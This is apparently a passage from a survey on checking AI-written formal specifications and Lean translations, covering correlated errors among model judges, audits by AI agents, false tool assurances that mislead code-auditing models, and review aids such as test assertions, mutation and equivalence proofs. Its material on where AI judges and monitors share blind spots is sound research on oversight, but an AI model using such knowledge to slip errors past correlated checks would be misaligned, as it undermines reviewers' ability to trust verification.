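With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, nine model judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models'.

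An average correlation can also obscure questions that every model gets wrong. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger test failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail only 2.3%. Some of the 17 problems may have faulty answer keys. Where the key is correct, a vote among these models could not have produced the right answer, because none of them gave it.

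The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. This figure is a poor guide to how models judge formal statements, because an event that nobody could have predicted gives every forecaster a similar error.

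### GPT-5.2 and Gemini on the same Lean translations

There is less evidence on formal statements, and it is easier to misread. In *FormalScience* (2026), two model judges rated Lean translations, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37. This doesn't show how often the judges make the same errors, because two perfect judges would have a correlation of 1 without making any.

The same problem affects a result from Zhang and colleagues, who found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Most of those translations are probably faithful, and two good judges should both accept them. In an audit of 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, an expert rejected three, or about 4%. Suppose that rate holds for all the accepted translations and Gemini accepts every faithful one. Agreement would then be about 96% if Gemini caught every error and 100% if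 it caught none, so a high agreement rate alone is weak evidence that the two models miss the same errors.

The audit is more informative, though its sample was small. The expert rejected three of the 72 translations, and Gemini, the second judge, had accepted all three. Gemini had rejected only two, both of which the expert considered faithful.

An agent running on GPT-5.2 wrote these translations, so one of the judges was checking its own model's work. The two judges gave these verdicts on the agent's 198 compiling translations:

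| | GPT-5.2 accepted | GPT-5.2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini accepted | 131 | 27 |
| Gemini rejected | 3 | 37 |

Human reviewers confirmed errors in 53 of the 64 translations that GPT-5.2 rejected. Gemini rejected only 37 of the 64, so it missed at least 16 errors that GPT-5.2 caught. Of the three translations that only Gemini rejected, one had a confirmed error. GPT-5.2 was therefore a better judge of its own translations than Gemini was, and it caught errors it had made as the writer. One likely reason is that the writing agent kept editing until its statement compiled, while the judge only had to compare the statement's meaning with the source.

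Gemini caught only one confirmed error that GPT-5.2 missed. The expert's audit suggests that about six of the 131 translations that both judges accepted are also wrong. Gemini may therefore have caught about one in seven of the errors that GPT-5.2 missed, compared with as many as 70% of the errors that GPT-5.2 caught. We would see this pattern if the two judges tend to miss the same errors. But Gemini's true rate on the errors that GPT-5.2 caught could be well below 70%, and the estimate of six depends on three errors found by one expert.

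### Two agents and 38 defects

A better test of overlap is an audit in which most findings had a machine-checked proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 43 software projects translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications. Models did much of the translation, and people reviewed every definition and specification. The team also had AI agents try to prove specifications wrong. An agent could submit a Lean proof that the project's own reference code violates a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that several specifications contradict each other.

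One such contradiction survived manual review. Base64 encodes data using 64 ordinary characters, plus = as padding. One specification required a function to recognise = as padding, while another required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of 9 and A, a range that includes =. No program can satisfy both, as an agent running GPT-5.5 proved in one line.

The audit found 38 defective specifications in nine projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. Codex therefore added five defects to Claude's total, an increase of 15%. Ye and colleagues conclude that a second auditor adds little, but an increase of that size could matter a great deal in a safety argument. Codex also rejected a faulty repair to four of the specifications, which would have left them false for very long inputs.

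Capture–recapture, the method applied earlier to VeriContest's reviewers, gives an idea of how many defects both agents missed. Codex found 25 of Claude's 33 defects, or 76%. If it found the same share of all defects, its 30 were 76% of the total:

33 × 30 / 25 = 39.6, or about 40.

That estimate would leave only about two defects undiscovered. But as with the human reviewers, the estimate is too low if some defects are easy for both agents to find and others are hard for both. If there were really 60 defects, independent searches that found 33 and 30 of them would have about 16 or 17 in common. The agents had 25 in common, which would require a correlation of 0.57 between their misses.

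| True number of defects | Missed by both agents | Correlation that fits the counts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | about 0 |
| 45 | 7 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 22 | 0.57 |

With a correlation like those Chen and Kohli measured on other tasks, the agents would have missed roughly ten defects instead of two. We can't tell from the counts which row is right, because defects that neither agent could ever find don't affect them. There could be a hundred such defects and the estimate would still be 40.

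There is some reason to expect that both agents would miss some of the same defects. When Ye and colleagues asked agents to prove specifications, the agents often failed on the same ones. In one project, four agent configurations, each tested in two modes, all proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The six were about whole sequences of transactions, while the 17 were about single steps. The audit also required a proof of each reported defect, so both agents would probably miss a defect that was hard to prove.

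Seven of the 38 defects were in one project and had only two causes between them. An agent that understands a cause can find every specification it affects, so the 38 defects also aren't 38 separate discoveries. There could be a bias in the other direction too. If the team repaired some defects after one agent found them but before the other looked, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

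The estimate also covers only errors that make a specification false, impossible to satisfy or inconsistent with other specifications. A specification that is too weak has none of these faults, so the agents could not have reported it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't establish completeness, and they rely on manual review for that.

### When a judge trusts a false assurance

Two judges can also miss the same error because they read the same misleading information. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models that look for security bugs respond to notes from a program-analysis tool. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a real vulnerability and one with the fix. Some notes were true. Others wrongly described a missing safety check as present, or an existing one as missing. The models were also given the code, so they could have checked every note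 against it.

Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. When a note falsely claimed a check was missing, the models tended to look for the check and find it. They disputed false assurances much less often.

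When a model verified each note in a separate step before the audit, accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Instructions in the audit prompt did not reliably help.

Liu and Gao compare this behaviour to automation bias in people, with the model in the place of the human user. Their experiment used code, but a judge of formal statements receives similar assurances, such as the writer's comments or a note that the statement has a proof. A comment that misleads one judge may well mislead a judge from another company, and a human reviewer too.

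### Blind spots that people and models share

Reviewers can miss the same error because they lack the same knowledge, even without a misleading comment. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in each of five short functions, each breaking an industry-specific rule, and asked four AI reviewers to check each function five times without a specification. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule every time. Only Gemini noticed that another function had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and it did so in all five runs. Claude missed the swap and stated the wrong values as the official rule.

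Repeating the review added almost nothing, because in 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and function, the reviewer either caught the bug all five times or missed it all five times. Zietsman calls the results only directional because the test was tiny and used deliberately obscure bugs. But they show that one model can fill a gap in another's knowledge, and that all of them can share a gap. An experienced medical coder would presumably have recognised the violation at once.

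A library definition in Lean can mislead both people and models. Both model judges and two of the three human reviewers missed the error in the translation that used `HasSum`, and so assumed absolute convergence. A model judge may therefore help people less with this type of error than its overall detection rate suggests.

But the overlap is far from complete. The Base64 contradiction had passed human review, and AI audits found errors in 11 of the 50 AnnalsChallenge statements after experts had checked them. People also catch errors that models miss. The expert found errors in three translations that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini had accepted.

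None of these cases gives a rate of overlap, because each begins with what one side had already approved or rejected. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' samples, Lean confirmed three errors that the human majority had accepted. The model judges had rejected two of the three, but those two came from a sample made up only of translations the judges had rejected. That sample could not have included any error that people and models both missed.

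## What helps a reviewer catch more errors?

A review aid is useful if it exposes errors that people missed without raising so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. Running postconditions on wrong outputs met that standard in VeriContest, where it exposed 60 weak specifications that experts had written or reviewed. Few other aids have evidence this direct. For most, researchers either ran software on formal statements without measuring whether it helped a reviewer, or studied people reviewing something other than formal statements.

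Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that must hold over time, and some participants already knew formal methods. On average, the participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. They tended to approve specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. To help reviewers, Siu and colleagues recommend clearer presentation and training, but didn't test either.

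Animating a specification can make it clearer to reviewers. *Validation Obligations* (2021) describes a formal model of new European train-control rules. Developing the model uncovered around 40 issues in the original requirements document, and visualizations of the model helped railway experts understand and correct them. There was no comparison group without the visualizations, so nobody knows how many issues the experts would have found from the text alone.

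### Tests that ignore the code

Dafny can check a test assertion without running the program. It uses only the precondition and postcondition, so the assertion tests the specification rather than the code. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) used such assertions on specifications that language models had written for 110 small programs.

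One program searches an array for x and returns a position where x occurs, or −1 if there is none. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition equivalent to this, where r is the result and `!in` means "not in":

```
ensures r == -1 ==> x !in a[..]
ensures r >= 0 ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == x
```

The code satisfies both lines, so Dafny verifies it. But neither line excludes results below −1, the same gap that let VeriContest's specification accept [−9, −8]. One test searches the array 3, 2, 1, 3 for the number 2 and asserts that the result is 1. Dafny can't prove this, because −7 would also satisfy the postcondition. Whoever wrote the test didn't have to think of −7, because asserting that the result is 1 rules out every other answer.

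In another attempt, the model also required the result to be the first position of x, which is too strong because the task allows any position. An assertion that a search for 3 returns position 0 or 3 still passes. To catch this kind of error, Faria and colleagues add assertions that should fail. If Dafny can prove that the search for 3 returns position 0, the specification is too strong, because position 3 is also correct.

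In seven of 165 of Claude Opus 4.5's failed attempts, Dafny verified the code, but the test assertions failed because the postcondition was weak or missing. Someone who relied on the verifier alone would have accepted all seven.

The researchers also compared the final specifications for all 110 programs with expert-written ones and found four that differed. One postcondition was too strong, and three preconditions allowed inputs that the description excluded, such as an empty array. Assertions that should fail can expose all four errors, but the researchers tried them on these programs only after the comparison had found the differences. A tester who didn't know about the errors might not have thought to write those assertions.

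The main drawback is the effort of writing the tests. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) calls this laborious and error-prone in Alloy, another specification language, and evaluates GPT-5 as the test writer. But if a model writes both the specification and the tests, both could contain the same misreading of the task. Tests can also raise false alarms, because Dafny sometimes needs a hint to prove a true assertion. For example, it may need the hint that 10 is divisible by 2 to confirm that a specification makes 10 non-prime.

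Faria and colleagues had seven students write specifications and other annotations with and without an AI tool. The students completed 86% of the tasks with the tool and 42% without it. The researchers did not measure how well the students caught errors or test whether the assertions help people review.

### Changing the program to test the specification

A tester who doesn't know the right answers can still test a specification by putting a bug in the program. If Dafny still verifies the program, the specification may be too weak. Amaral (2025) automated this in *MutDafny*, using 40 kinds of small change, and applied it to 794 published Dafny programs.

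Faria and colleagues report that the manual check covered 284 changed programs that still verified, made from 24 randomly chosen originals, and found five weak specifications. The method exposed errors that people had missed in published work, but it took about 57 inspections to find each one. Many of the other changes were false alarms, such as changes that had no effect on the output.

*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a way to avoid that kind of false alarm. The tool looks for a changed program that still verifies and an allowed input on which its output differs from the original's. This gives the reviewer a specific case, which they must still judge because both outputs may be right, as 0 and 3 are in the array search.

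### Warnings about subtraction and division

Lean's default values make some errors nearly invisible, but software can find the operations that cause them. When one of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers comes across a risky operation, it tries to prove the condition that would make the operation safe:

| Operation | Condition the checker tries to prove |
|---|---|
| a / b | b ≠ 0 |
| a − b in the natural numbers | b ≤ a |
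| The square root of x | 0 ≤ x |

The checker looks for the condition among the statement's hypotheses, then tries simplification and basic arithmetic. If a hypothesis is 0 < b, for example, it can derive that b is not 0. It warns only if every attempt fails. In the false version of Goldbach's conjecture, which requires (p + q) − n = 0, it would have to prove that n is at most p + q. Nothing in the statement implies this, so the checker should warn about the minus sign that readers misinterpret.

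These attempts succeed for only about 60% of safe operations, and the rest cause false alarms. Often the condition that makes an operation safe is in a definition or a type (such as a type that contains only positive numbers), where the checker doesn't look. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench, and 42 (76%) were real.

A "real" warning here means that nothing guarantees the condition, but the statement may still be true. For example, x/x ≤ 1 holds for every real x in Lean, including x = 0, where Lean sets x/x to 0. So a reviewer still has to work out whether that default value matters.

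When GPT-5.2 checked the 55 warnings, it dismissed 10 of the 13 false alarms but also 7 of the 42 real warnings. Some of the 150 warnings that a model dismissed on the full benchmark may therefore have been real errors that nobody had confirmed.

Even so, the warnings are correct much more often than the flags a model raises when asked generally to look for errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked models whether each of 92 statements contained each of six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the labelled errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct. The 30% is a little low because a flag counted as wrong if the statement had a different kind of error.

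The warnings cover only a narrow set of problems. For example, they would not help with a theorem that uses `HasSum` for a series that may not converge absolutely. No known experiment has tested whether reviewers who see the warnings catch more errors.

### Attempts to prove or disprove the statement

A counterexample that Lean has checked proves that a statement is false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' software looks for one among small values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. It also tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which would show that the statement is vacuous. If it finds either, the reviewer only has to decide whether the error is in the translation or the source.

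A suspiciously easy proof can also expose an error. Harmonic's Aristotle system solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a database of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial because the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then. Similar work on other Erdős problems showed that the formal version of Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis and that the formal version of Problem 480 had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

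This aid has found errors that people had missed, including contradictory specifications that had passed manual review in the Vero audit. An easy proof is weaker evidence of an error than a counterexample, because some problems really are easy. A failed proof attempt is not evidence that the statement is faithful.

### Comparing two independently written statements

If two people, or a person and a model, translate the same sentence separately, software can try to prove that their statements are equivalent. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, introduced a method for this called BEq. Their example is a theorem about a finite group G with an even number of elements. Apart from the declarations, the two versions are:

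```
theorem P (h : card G % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ a : G, a ≠ 1 ∧ a = a⁻¹
theorem Q (h : Even (card G)) :
    ∃ a : G, a ≠ 1 ∧ a = a⁻¹
```

BEq first assumes Q and tries to prove P. It needs to show that a number with remainder 0 after division by 2 is even, and can then apply Q. Next it assumes P and tries to prove Q. It uses one of Lean's search tools and, if that fails, tries short proofs suggested by a language model. Lean checks every proof, and the statements count as equivalent only if both directions succeed.

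The proofs of equivalence have to be short and simple. Any two true theorems are logically equivalent, because a proof of either one remains valid if you assume the other. Without a limit on length and complexity, a powerful prover could therefore show that Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4.

Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs of statements, of which experts had judged 70 equivalent. Converted into counts, the results were:

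| Method | Equivalent pairs recognized (of 70) | Different pairs wrongly accepted (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's built-in test of sameness | 8 | 0 |
| Majority vote of 16 answers from DeepSeek-V2.5 | 60 | 25 |
| BEq | 51 | 0 |

Lean's built-in test is very strict. It treats n + 0 as the same as n, but doesn't treat 0 + n as the same as n. BEq recognized many more equivalent pairs without accepting any that were different. It still missed 19, in some cases because the language model didn't find a proof.

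Poiroux and colleagues developed BEq+, which tries to prove that a translation is equivalent to a reference statement. It uses fixed proof strategies and no language model, so it runs on an ordinary processor. They tested it on 3,752 translations. Of those it proved equivalent, 98% were faithful, but it found proofs for only 48% of the faithful translations.

For this reason, a failure to prove equivalence does not show that a translation is wrong. In that test, nearly a fifth of the translations without a proof were faithful, even though most translations were wrong. The proportion would be much higher with a better translator. If 900 of 1,000 translations were faithful and BEq+ performed as it did in the test, it would find no proof for about 565 translations, and about 465 of those (82%) would be faithful. A reviewer who treated every failure as an error would get almost five false alarms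 for each real error.

A successful proof is more useful, but it shows only that two statements are equivalent. If the reference statement is wrong, as nearly a third of those in ProofNet originally were, a translation with the same mistake will match it. Two models that misread a sentence in the same way would also produce equivalent statements. The comparison is most informative when the two writers are likely to make different mistakes.

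### Writing a version before reading the model's

Equivalence checks would work well in reviews where the reviewer writes a formal statement before seeing the model's. If software proves the two equivalent, only mistakes they share can remain. If it can't, the reviewer can compare the two statements to look for errors. No known study has tested this procedure on formal statements. The evidence for it comes from other tasks, where people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming their own view.

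The drawback is that someone has to write every statement by hand, which is the work that autoformalization is supposed to save. It takes less work to write only the top-level statement, such as the main theorem, and let models write the lemmas and the proof. Lean's strictest checking procedure already works this way. A faulty lemma can't make the final theorem false, so the person can concentrate on the top-level statement, where the proof checker offers no protection.

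Handwritten statements can contain errors, however, as those in AnnalsChallenge did. A handwritten theorem can also depend on definitions that a model wrote, and someone has to read those too.

### Prompts that slow people down

Designers of AI tools sometimes make people stop and think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring written reasons or delaying the AI's answer. The idea comes from safety practices such as checklists in medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The prompts that worked best also tended to frustrate people.

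Their own experiment shows that the wording of a prompt can matter. They gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and a draft based on it, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. After a first look, participants received one of four treatments:

- An "assumptions" prompt asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of the plan.
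- A "what if" prompt asked them to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Some participants answered both prompts.
- A control group just clicked a button to proceed.

Participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers counted a missed error as overreliance. Overreliance was highest in the "what if" group and lowest in the "assumptions" group, a significant difference. But no prompt led to significantly less overreliance than the button alone. People who answered both prompts gave the highest helpfulness ratings but did no better than the control group.

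Even the advantage of the "assumptions" prompt is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the order of the groups' overall accuracy reversed, and the "assumptions" group became the least accurate. People were also more accurate on tasks with planted errors in the adjusted analysis, though they were less accurate on them in the raw results. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis swapped the codes for right and wrong answers.

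The results may not carry over to formal statements. A question about what a theorem assumes could well lead a reviewer to a missing hypothesis. The "what if" prompt differs from testing an extreme case, such as an empty list, because people had to imagine a consequence, while a test case has a definite answer that Lean or Dafny can calculate.

Requiring reviewers to give written reasons only for rejections may make them more willing to approve, as happened in the emissions experiment when people had to correct the figures they rejected. Requiring reasons for approvals too would keep approval from being less work. For example, a reviewer who approves a specification could give a wrong answer that it rejects and identify the line that rejects it. Nobody appears to have tested this on formal statements.

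### Two independent reviewers

Of these changes in procedure, only adding a second reviewer is supported by direct evidence from experts reviewing formal specifications. In VeriContest, two experts found about 75% more errors than one would have found on average alone, with few false alarms.

The gain from a second reviewer depends on both reviewers recording their verdicts separately and rechecking any specification that either one objects to, because one expert usually missed what the other found. A second reviewer also doubles the amount of reading, which is hard to manage when a model produces thousands of specifications.

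Two reviewers with the same training may also share a mistaken belief about a definition. For a theorem in Lean, pairing someone who knows the library well with someone who knows the subject may therefore work better, though no study has compared such pairs with other pairs of experts.
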